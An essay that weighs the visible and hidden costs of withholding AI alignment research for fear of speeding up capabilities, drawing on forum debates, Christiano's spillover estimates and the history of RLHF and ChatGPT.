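# Visible and Unseen Costs of Withholding Alignment Research

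## Why the two costs of withholding are seen so differently

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and to detect when they do not. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable. Researchers who expect very capable AI to be dangerous worry that this could bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to make them safe. Some have therefore dropped lines of work or kept results to themselves, and a funder can turn down a grant for the same reason.

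Publishing a result may speed up the systems its author fears, and withholding one may delay the methods that would make those systems safe. People can usually trace the damage from publishing to a paper with a date and named authors, but the damage from withholding leaves no such record. This difference may push the field towards too much caution.

### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. It defines alignment as the system's propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Under these definitions, a system can become more capable without becoming more likely to use its capabilities as people intend.

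Research findings are harder to separate into alignment and capabilities than the definitions suggest. One example is chain of thought, a technique in which an AI model generates intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps can make the answer to a hard problem more accurate, which is a gain in capabilities. They also give some indication of how the model arrived at the answer, which helps people check it for unwanted behaviour. A researcher who found the technique while looking for a way to monitor models would also have found a way to make them more capable.

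A capabilities spillover is an unintended gain in capabilities that results from alignment research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call it a "capabilities externality" and explain it by comparing a new model with an existing one. If the new model scores higher on some measure of safety and is also more capable in general, the extra general capability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat it as bad in itself, since a more capable system may avoid some failures and cause others.

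The amount of spillover can vary a good deal within one topic. They say truthfulness can involve accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. Work on accuracy plainly raises capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to build AI systems with a given level of capability, usually a dangerous one. To "advance" or "shorten" timelines is to make those systems arrive sooner. People worry about spillovers mostly because they could shorten timelines, which would leave less time for alignment research.

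An infohazard, short for information hazard, is true information whose spread may cause harm. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some forum writers say "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of infohazard, two of which help explain why an AI researcher might hesitate to make even a vague remark. A general idea can be hazardous without details, because a well-prepared developer may need only to learn that something is possible. Drawing attention to an idea can also add to the risk, even when the idea is already published.

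Bostrom declines to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so calling information an "infohazard" doesn't settle whether withholding it would do more harm than releasing it. His catalogue also includes a harm from avoiding a subject, since important areas may be neglected if able researchers and their sponsors stay away to protect their reputations.

### Who does the withholding

Withholding can mean not doing a piece of research, not publishing it or not funding it. Different people make these decisions, with different amounts of information.

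The researcher, or whoever sets the team's agenda, makes the decision not to do the work. They make it before any result exists, based on a guess about what they would find. For instance, Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of Convergence Analysis have advised people drawn to interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to consider safer topics, or safer sub-topics within it.

The author or the author's employer decides whether to withhold a paper, and can look at an actual result when deciding. An author can also withhold a paper partially, by showing it only to a few trusted colleagues. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that made non-disclosure its default in 2018, has encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed insofar as it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Researchers also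 withhold ideas in conversation. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes writes that other safety researchers sometimes ask him how he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks) will work. He answers that his opinions are either wrong or infohazards, and he keeps them to himself.

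Philanthropists, companies and government agencies decide which proposals not to fund, and they often understand the technical details less well than the applicants. Recent advice to them leans towards spending and openness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out research priorities on behalf of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, to draw public and private money into safety research. It says that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what people learn often benefits every party, with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

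That claim is about what one company or country loses to another by sharing. Those who favor withholding fear that a result will speed up every developer at once, which could happen without any of them gaining on the rest. A finding might therefore give rivals little advantage, in the sense Casper and Mindermann have in mind, and still shorten timelines.

### What an observer sees afterwards

In this section, research is harmful if publishing it would do more damage through spillover than good through alignment progress, and harmless if the good would outweigh the damage. Nobody knows for certain which kind a piece of work is when deciding whether to publish it. Either kind can be published or withheld, so there are four possible outcomes.

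| Outcome | Right decision? | What an observer later sees |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful work published | No | A dated paper with named authors, and later systems or papers that build on it. Critics can point to the chain. |
| Harmless work published | Yes | The paper and whatever alignment work grows out of it. Few or no capability gains lead back to it. |
| Harmful work withheld | Yes | Nothing. The damage did not happen. |
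| Harmless work withheld | No | Nothing. The alignment progress did not happen. |

Withholding a dangerous result looks the same from outside as withholding a useful, safe one, because in both cases no paper appears. There may be private traces, such as a draft on a hard drive or a rejected applicant who remembers the proposal and takes it to another funder. But nobody can tell from a draft what other researchers would have done with it, which is what the decision depended on.

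People usually improve their judgement by finding out when they were wrong. Suppose a research group is unsure about twenty papers, and it publishes ten and withholds ten. Two years later a company builds a much stronger model with a method from one of the published papers, and the group concludes that it misjudged that one. It now has a rough error rate of one in ten for its decisions to publish, but it has no error rate for its decisions to withhold, because it can't tell whether seven of those ten papers were safe and useful or none were. If the group reacts to its one known mistake by withholding more, it will be able to check a smaller share of its decisions.

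The group learns something from the nine uneventful papers and could relax its rule based on them. But they are weak evidence about the other ten, because the group presumably withheld the papers that worried it most.

Tracing an event to a published method does not measure the harm of publishing, since the company that used the method might have found it on its own a few months later. The blank in the table covers both cases where withholding was right and cases where it was wrong, because a researcher who withheld an idea can no more prove that it was dangerous than a critic can prove that it was good.

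### The complaint of October 2023

A forum author who posts as 307th made a deliberately provocative case against withholding in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023). The post argues that people who set out to make AI go well now treat slowing it down as an end in itself, and that fear of shortening timelines is paralysing them.

307th objects to some attempts at a slowdown but not all, and sorts them by whom they affect. Government enforcement, through regulation or bans, binds everyone, or at least a large group not selected for concern about AI risk. Voluntary coordination would be something like OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic agreeing to pause capabilities work, and it can reach only organisations that already worry about the risk. Individual withdrawal is one person refraining from some activity for fear of advancing timelines. 307th's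 objection is to individual withdrawal, which includes leaving alignment research unpublished.

The sorting matters because only the people who care withdraw. Everyone else carries on, so without consensus about the risk, withdrawal can slow AI but cannot stop it. 307th weighs that limited benefit against several costs of withdrawing from alignment work. The people who build the most advanced systems do not see research that might have made those systems safer, and the alignment community drifts further from the rest of AI research. Alignment research also gets worse, because researchers avoid certain topics and no longer talk freely even to one another.

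The most serious claimed cost is the loss of promising alignment work. According to 307th, working out how to build an aligned general intelligence necessarily involves knowing how to build a general intelligence at all. Promising alignment work will therefore tend to have implications for capabilities, and a researcher who avoids such spillovers will avoid the work most likely to succeed. If that is right, the loss is much larger than the number of missing papers suggests, since they would include many of the best.

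People disagree about how far safety and capabilities research overlap. Hendrycks and Mazeika think researchers can work on many important and tractable safety problems without advancing general capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate ordinary image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, but researchers can improve detection without simply raising accuracy. This shows that safety can improve separately from capabilities in one well-measured task, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of the work that a general intelligence would require, where 307th expects the two to be entangled. One commenter on the post thought the best alignment work is theoretical and needs no large models, so researchers could pause the empirical work that promotes capabilities for a while and lose little.

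307th concludes that the benefit of withdrawal does not come close to outweighing its cost, but the post's central weakness is that it estimates neither and leaves readers to decide how much time withdrawal gains. The kinds of cost it describes are plausible. Byrnes, who disagreed with much of the post, accepted that alignment researchers will produce better work faster the more freely they share it, and that publishing some results may not be enough if the ones held back turn out to be essential.

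### Deciding case by case

In the comments under the post, Byrnes treats 307th's points as real considerations, but ones that others can outweigh. He mainly wants people to weigh costs and benefits separately for each decision. For example, an interpretability researcher should consider whether to do a project and then, separately, whether to publish the result. Byrnes publishes some of his own ideas and withholds others on this basis.

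Byrnes also thinks 307th overlooked a common situation. A researcher has an idea, X, that would matter a great deal if true, and that people would then be bound to discover while building AGI. She can keep X to herself until someone else publishes it, then talk freely about the alignment work that depends on it. Byrnes regards not publishing in such cases as a clear win. In the discussion of *Endgame safety for AGI*, he adds that alignment researchers have plenty of other productive work to do in the meantime, and that if a company discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can do the work that depends on it. The commenter he was answering described the opposing view, that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it.

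The argument is good, but narrower than it may seem. Suppose other researchers would find X in *d* months without help. Publishing it now brings that one ingredient forward by at most *d* months, and withholding it delays the dependent alignment work by at most *d* months. Both figures shrink as *d* gets smaller, so the near-certainty that someone will soon publish X is not by itself a reason to withhold it. Withholding is better only if a month's delay to X does more good than a month's delay to the alignment work does harm. Byrnes believes it does, because there are other useful projects to work on. The waiting strategy also assumes that enough time will remain after X appears. If the dependent work needs five years and X appears two years before the first dangerous system, the work will not be finished in time.

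The argument does not apply to some ideas. People building AI systems may have no reason to look for a finding that matters mostly for alignment and only slightly for capabilities, so its author could wait a very long time for someone else to discover it.

307th disagreed with the case-by-case approach, arguing that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to reduce AI risk. 307th also offered psychological reasons why people overrate the danger of acting. Byrnes objected that some actions shorten timelines a great deal for negligible benefit, and that people who have resolved not to think about timelines can't recognise those actions. Byrnes is right on this point, because an effect on timelines that is usually small is still worth checking for if it is occasionally large.

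But careful weighing does not supply the missing feedback. Byrnes prefers his own practice to any blanket policy, but he calls it stressful and admits, "I never know (and never will know) if I'm making the right decisions." This is consistent with the table, in which even a person who weighs every case conscientiously sees nothing after deciding to withhold, whether the decision was good or bad.

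None of this shows that the field withholds too much. That would also require that withholding loses more in alignment progress than it prevents in harm, and that the people who decide give this loss too little weight. The lost work might have been of little use, in which case overlooking it does no damage. Or researchers and funders might allow for the loss adequately even though they cannot see it, as Byrnes at least tries to do. They might even publish too much, if career and grant rewards for publishing outweigh their concern about spillover that mostly harms other people.

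## Estimating both costs in the same units

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared lost alignment progress and shortened timelines in the same units in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 forum post by Andrea Miotti and co-authors. He told them that a useful version of their post would need numbers, and he supplied some of his own. These were guesses based on how he saw the field in early 2023.

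### Christiano's model

The model concerns researchers who work on "existential safety", a group that includes alignment researchers and some of their neighbours. It has three inputs:

- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore spillovers, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
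- C is the harm done by bringing capabilities forward one month, divided by the good done by bringing safety research forward one month. He guessed 10.

Multiplying the three puts the harm from spillovers at between 1% and 10% of the good that safety research does.

To see why, suppose A is 10% and every safety researcher works for a month without considering spillovers. Together they produce one month of safety progress. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have added about a tenth of a month of capabilities progress. Their safety work accidentally adds a tenth of that, so dangerous systems arrive a hundredth of a month sooner, or about seven hours. A month of earlier arrival does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so those seven hours cancel about three days of the month's safety progress. If A is 1%, the spillover cancels only about seven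 hours of it.

This estimate assumes that progress is proportional to the number of people working on it. That probably overstates the spillover, because extra researchers in a crowded field tend to add less than their share.

If dangerous systems arrive a month early, the world loses a month of safety research and a month of everything else that would have reduced the risk, such as work on regulation. Setting C at 10 assumes that safety research is about a tenth of that total, so losing the month would be about ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research alone. Christiano was unsure whether there were 2, 10 or 100 other activities of similar importance. He thought C had been much lower in the past, when there was little useful preparation, and expected it to rise as the wider world responded to AI.

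### Where the sign flips

Christiano thought B was his most substantive disagreement with the broader safety community. Others seemed to him to put B near 100%, and often closer to ten times when they considered only good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a share of the good for each of these values, with C held at 10.

| B | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano's guess) | 1% | 10% |
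| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Safety research that ignores spillovers does more harm than good once the product passes 100%. The product reaches 100% at B = 10 if safety researchers are 1% of the field, and at B = 1 if they are 10% of it. Christiano wrote that B = 1 would make spillovers worth thinking about and that B = 10 would make them a major consideration in choosing projects. But with his larger value of A, B = 10 would mean that the average safety researcher does ten times as much harm as good and should stop.

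B could be above 1, meaning that people help capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose, if thinking about safety leads them to ideas that capabilities researchers rarely have. It could also be above 1 in one area of safety research and not in others. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect that teaching models what users want will predictably advance capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship.

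The table shows whether safety research as a whole does more good than harm, but people who withhold work are usually choosing between projects. Suppose a researcher could drop her project for one with no spillover and somewhat less value to safety. If the harm from spillovers equals 10% of her current project's safety value, she should switch only if she would lose less than 10% of that value. If the harm equals 1%, almost any loss of safety value is reason enough not to switch. With B = 1 and A = 5%, she should accept a loss of up to half.

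The inputs are also averages over the whole field. A project with twenty times the usual spillover and ordinary safety value would have a cost of 20% to 200% on Christiano's figures, so a favourable average doesn't justify every project.

### The correction to 1%, and the price of avoiding topics

Christiano thought his own range was too high. He set C by assuming that safety research is only a tenth of everything that reduces the risk, but in the model only capabilities research shortens timelines. More computing power, experience with products and a growing skilled workforce shorten them too. Counting both sides the same way, he put capabilities research at less than 30% of everything that shortens timelines. Multiplying the range by 0.3 gives 0.3% to 3%, and his personal estimate was about 1%. The same correction moves the point where the sign flips to a B of about 3 if A is 10%, and about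 33 if A is 1%.

The correction is reasonable in principle, since it would be odd to count every activity that reduces risk but only one that shortens timelines. However, the 30% is another guess, and he did not show how he reached it.

He also argued that avoiding topics is an inefficient way to reduce spillovers. He wrote that completely avoiding 30% of possible safety topics is much worse than reducing safety output by 30%, because returns diminish and researchers get in one another's way. He guessed that it is "at least 2-4x worse than just scaling down everything."

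The upper figure can't be literally right if "scaling down everything" means losing 30% of output. Four times 30% is 120%, and the field can't lose more output than it has. The multiplier could be at most about 3.3, at which point the remaining 70% of topics would produce nothing.

The numbers make sense on another reading, in which "scaling down" means removing 30% of the researchers from every topic. With diminishing returns, this reduces output by less than 30%. If output in each topic grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, the field loses about 16%. If the field instead abandons 30% of topics and loses the people working on them, it loses the full 30%, which is nearly twice as much. If returns diminish faster, with output growing as the fourth root, abandoning topics loses about 3.5 times as much as scaling down. The claim holds on this reading, but the loss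 from abandoning topics is only 30%.

Even 30% may overestimate the loss, because people who avoid a topic usually move to another one. In the square-root example, moving everyone from the abandoned topics to the others brings the loss back down to 16%. The loss would be larger if the abandoned topics were unusually valuable, as 307th believes, or if other work depended on them.

With Christiano's inputs, the conclusion still holds despite all of this. Avoiding the topics could save at most 1% to 10% of the value of safety research, and only if those topics contained all of the spillover, so a 16% loss would outweigh the saving. If B is 1 and A is 10%, avoidance could save up to 100% and be well worth it.

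### Whether small accelerations compound

Miotti and co-authors argued that small accelerations have large consequences. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until a line of research runs out. They drew such a curve, raised it slightly at an early point, and showed it reaching the first "lethal" AGI much sooner. They also argued that if every alignment researcher dismissed such effects, the accelerations would quickly add up.

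Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that the increase in the graph was not small, because it brought the date forward by a third to a half of the time remaining and so represented as much progress as everybody else would make in that period. He also argued that compounding adds nothing if capabilities grow exponentially. He wrote this growth as *dC/dt = kC*, where *C* is the level of capabilities (not Christiano's C) and *k* is a constant. To find how much a discovery shortens timelines, one estimates how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

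An example from Miotti and co-authors helps show that Shah is right about this model. They imagined a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. Suppose total investment started at $100 billion and grew at the same rate. Without the discovery, it would have taken about 1.3 months to grow by $2 billion. Ten years later, the world with the discovery is still 1.3 months ahead, even though the gap in dollars has grown.

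If the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has got, a discovery puts the field where it would have been some weeks later, and the field then follows the same path, those weeks early. The argument for compounding therefore fails even if growth is hyperbolic (faster than exponential), a case where a commenter suggested it might hold. Under hyperbolic growth, however, a given percentage gain saves more weeks early on, when the field would have needed longer to make it.

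Compounding would matter if a discovery permanently raised the growth rate. Raising it by 2% (from 20% a year to 20.4%, for example) would bring forward a threshold ten years away by a little over two months, and one twenty years away by about twice as much. Miotti and co-authors describe how this could happen, with more impressive models attracting attention and investment. But their graph doesn't estimate the effect, and they said that detailed modelling would not be a good use of their time. They correctly warn that everybody's accelerations add up, but Christiano's model already allows for this because A counts all safety researchers together.

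They also said they were most concerned about people who deliberately advance capabilities and justify it as helpful to alignment. Christiano agreed that this matters far more than spillovers from safety work. An estimate of spillovers is therefore little help in deciding whether a safety-minded company should build more powerful models.

Christiano thinks that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous systems forward by less than a year, perhaps only half a year, because computing power, investment and training people also take time. Some of the lost time comes back later, when he thinks it is worth more because safety research becomes more useful as researchers study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Losing a year now and regaining half a year later cancels out if later time is worth twice as much, but leaves a net loss of half a year if it is worth the same. He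 still judged that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful overall.

The only evidence in the discussion counts weakly against him. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, described a preliminary comparison of two views of technological progress. In one, progress follows an underlying trend, so a large advance is little guide to when the field will reach a distant goal. In the other, separate advances accumulate, and a large one brings the goal closer. Large advances in the group's data did not seem to slow later progress, which fits the second view better and suggests that later progress does not make up for lost time. The commenter stressed that the dataset was small and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

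### Serial and parallel research

All of this assumes that people can trade safety progress for time at a steady rate. Nate Soares disputes that in *A note about differential technological development*, where he distinguishes research that many people can do at once from research that has to happen in sequence.

In Soares's toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in chunks of five years. The other 100 are serial, forming four chunks that take 25 years each no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Shortening timelines by two years then guarantees failure, even if researchers complete all 900 parallel person-years in exchange. Soares considers observing the behaviour of current systems closer to parallel work, and developing a theoretical understanding of minds closer to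 serial work.

In terms of Christiano's model, Soares is saying that C depends on the project. If parallel work would be finished in time anyway, getting a month ahead on it is worth nothing, so C is infinite. Getting a month ahead on all of the serial work makes up for exactly one lost month, so C is 1. A researcher who accepts the toy example should therefore worry a lot about spillovers from parallel work and hardly at all about spillovers from serial work.

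Losing two years is decisive in the example because the margin is only one year. If AGI were 40 years away, the loss would do no damage, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would be too late anyway. Nobody knows the real margin. If it were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years, a two-year loss would have a 10% chance of being decisive. With A and B both at 10%, ten years of spillovers from the whole safety field would bring AGI forward by about five weeks, which would have a 0.5% chance of being decisive under the same assumption. If B were 1 instead, the chance would be 5%. So even with a hard serial limit, the conclusion depends on B.

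Christiano rejects the premise and says Soares gave no evidence or argument for it. That is a little harsh, because Soares points to episodes in mathematics and physics where progress seemed to depend on a new generation of researchers. But he does not show that alignment resembles those episodes or estimate how many serial years it needs.

Commenters on *A note about differential technological development* raised two further difficulties. One asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, and safety researchers contribute only to the parallel part, their spillovers barely shorten timelines. The same commenter guessed that Soares expects little serial work to remain on capabilities, and the argument depends on something like that. Another pointed out that engineering can speed up enormously when more people join, as it has in wartime. Someone replied that alignment is not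 yet a well-specified engineering problem, so there is nothing definite for a large workforce to build. That seems a fair answer for theoretical work, but much less so for research on existing models, where people can already run many experiments in parallel.

### If the safety work does not help

In Christiano's experience, people who think a project is harmful overall most often believe that its safety work doesn't improve safety, which makes the harm from spillover look enormous by comparison. If a project achieves only a hundredth of the safety progress its author expects, spillover that seemed to offset 1% of the project's value offsets all of it.

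Christiano replied that the spillover is then a distraction, because the work would be a poor use of time even if it had no effect on capabilities. He said critics should argue about that directly. He is right when the decision is whether to do or fund the work, since useless research isn't worth the time or money. Publication is different because the researcher has already spent the time. If a finished result is useless for alignment and slightly useful for capabilities, the spillover is a good reason to keep it private.

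### Ratio or weighted difference

Dan Hendrycks and Christiano use different rules for comparing projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, and they recommend that more cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether. They suggest that researchers report a new method's effect on both a safety score and a proxy for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test.

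Christiano would multiply the acceleration of timelines by a weight, X, and subtract the result from the safety progress. If one unit is the progress a researcher makes in a year, his guesses imply that X equals A × C, which is between 0.1 and 1. The weight is low because a researcher-year is a much larger share of the safety field than of AI research as a whole.

Suppose two projects need the same number of researchers. The narrow project yields 2 units of safety and 0.1 units of capabilities, a ratio of 20. The broad project yields 10 units of safety and 2 of capabilities, a ratio of 5, so the ratio favours the narrow project. With X = 1, the weighted difference is 1.9 for the narrow project and 8 for the broad one, so Christiano's rule favours the broad project. The rules agree only if X is above about 4.2, and the broad project does net harm only if X is above 5.

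The weighted difference is the better guide when researchers are scarce, because the ratio ignores how much a project achieves. A trivial safety result with no spillover has an infinite ratio. The ratio makes more sense if the field has fixed a limit on total spillover. Under a limit of 2 units, the field could run one broad project that produces 10 units of safety or twenty narrow ones that together produce 40, though the narrow projects would need twenty times as many researchers.

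For a single project, the two rules always give the same answer, since the weighted difference is positive exactly when the ratio is greater than X. Under either rule, somebody has to estimate X before calling a project harmful. The strict version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice doesn't require that estimate, so it is easier to apply and harder to skew in one's own favour.

Both rules also need a believable measure of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as poorly defined and inconsistently measured, with an unclear relationship between its benchmarks and general capabilities. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a project can appear to have improved safety when it has mostly produced a capabilities spillover.

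### Newer figures for A, B and C

Newer counts make it easier to estimate A. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences because the third had not yet taken place. The count leaves out reports, blog posts and rejected papers, which are a large part of safety work. It may also include papers with little bearing on the most serious risks.

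Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. Counting only papers with such a link would lower the share to about 1.3%.

Another figure comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which estimated how many staff at the companies building the most advanced models work on safety. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. This is probably a low estimate of A, since the total includes employees who do no research.

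| Measure of A in 2026 | A | Spillover cost if B = 10% and C = 10 | B at which the sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers on safety | 8.3% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| The same, with a link to a listed safety organisation or funder | about 1.3% | about 1.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | 3.4% | 3.4% | 2.9 |

All three fall inside Christiano's range, so the newer counts don't overturn his estimate, but they do suggest that the answer has changed. If the conference share is the right measure, A has risen more than fivefold since 2023. Assuming B and C have stayed the same, spillovers now offset more than five times as large a share of the value of safety work, because each researcher contributes a smaller part of a month's safety progress while losing a month does as much harm as before.

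Including a wider range of AI workers in the denominator would instead make A much smaller. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million job postings for AI development in the United States between 2010 and February 2026. The count includes jobs deploying AI systems as well as jobs designing and training them. It measures postings rather than workers, however, and many of these jobs involve no research.

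None of these counts measures B, but the conference data suggest that B varies within the field. The safety papers from 2019 to 2026 include 657 on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 298 on robustness to adversarial inputs. Alignment training changes how a model behaves for its users, so it probably has a higher B than work that only inspects a finished model.

AI systems that do research complicate all three inputs. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. In that case, A should count the work that AI systems do as well as the number of people. If safety researchers are 8% of the field and everyone else becomes ten times as productive, A falls to about 0.9%. The estimated cost of spillovers falls with it, even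 though the world is in more danger, because accidental contributions are small next to everything else speeding up capabilities.

B and C might rise enough to offset this. *Can we safely automate alignment research* discusses the difficulty of evaluating AI-produced research, which can also slow the automation of capabilities research. An alignment researcher who solved this problem would help both fields, which points to a high B. The essay also raises the possibility that broad automation of science comes too late in a period of very rapid AI progress, after most of the time needed for alignment research has gone. A month saved just before that point could matter far more than a month did in 2023, so C would be higher for any work that used up that month.

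## What the best-known capabilities spillovers show

People who urge caution about publishing alignment research tend to cite the same few cases. The most famous is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers helped develop and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Another is H3, a language model design that drew on interpretability research. People also cite chain-of-thought prompting, which players of a computer game discovered, as evidence that progress slows when an idea stays within a small group. Tracing who borrowed what from whom in these cases is fairly easy, but estimating how much the borrowing sped up progress is much harder.

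### From RLHF to ChatGPT

A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. RLHF changes this by training the model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3 that follow instructions.

First, people wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving every answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so a one-point lead gives a probability of about 73%. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to give higher-scoring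 answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model produced by imitation.

RLHF counts as alignment research because it makes a model do more of what people want, and it also made GPT-3 much more useful. OpenAI's testers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

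Christiano and colleagues demonstrated RLHF in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI adapted it to language models over the next few years. OpenAI used much the same procedure to train ChatGPT for conversation and released it in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Whether RLHF made the difference

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. A critic in the comments answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

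The best evidence on the first claim comes from two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning, in which a model imitates chosen examples, and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have worked very similarly for ChatGPT.

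The comparison may show only what the reinforcement-learning step added to a model that had already learned from human feedback. According to another commenter, text-davinci-002 was trained on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, which some people also count as RLHF. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, which would further weaken the comparison.

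The critic doubted that supervised learning could have replaced RLHF, because collecting the examples would take a lot of work and the method would give less control over what a chatbot says. The critic thought earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said controversial things, while Christiano thought they had failed mostly because the underlying models were far weaker.

A possible test came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The critic thought Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". But the claim about Sydney's training was based on a guess by the writer Gwern, and one bad product can't show how well a careful team could have done with the same method. Another commenter mentioned Character.AI, whose chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on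 prompts and training on role-play dialogue, though the commenter couldn't rule out that it also used RLHF.

### Whether others would have done it

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, someone else might have supplied it soon afterwards. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and would have done RLHF or something equally good. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes this sort of argument on the grounds that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that looked obvious could have gone unused for some time.

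The critic similarly argued that no other company focused on capabilities, except perhaps Anthropic, had built an RLHF pipeline. That overlooks DeepMind, which described an RLHF-trained chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT appeared. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had previously worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow is not a fully independent discovery. The critic also thought Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI.

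Schulman's example shows that the answer depends on whose decision one imagines changing. He could well have filled the gap left by one author withholding one paper, but if everyone worried about AI risk had avoided the subject, he might have stayed away too. A researcher deciding whether to publish controls only her own paper, so the first case is the relevant one for her, while the second is relevant to a rule that the whole field would follow.

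Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. He was right, but the same applies to the harm, because any extra time alignment researchers had to study RLHF and its failures was also extra time for companies to use it.

### How much the release mattered

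Christiano attributed much of the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI's decision to let anyone use it for free. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational agent well before ChatGPT and used it for research with almost no publicity. This is good evidence that RLHF alone did not cause the rush of investment, but it doesn't show that the release would have caused one without RLHF, since people might have lost interest in a free chatbot that answered badly. One commenter had tried conversations with text-davinci-002, found them unimpressive, and noticed a clear improvement on ChatGPT's first day.

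Christiano and his critic agreed more about the size of the effect than about its cause. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

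The critic believed the extra money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect through competition between companies. These figures cover the whole ChatGPT release, so RLHF's share would be smaller unless ChatGPT would have had no effect without RLHF.

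They also leave out anything RLHF contributed later. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding them for correct answers, often ones a program can check. Practice with RLHF may have helped companies do this with large models. But PPO came from ordinary reinforcement-learning research, and a team that wanted to train models on mathematics problems would have had its own reasons to try it.

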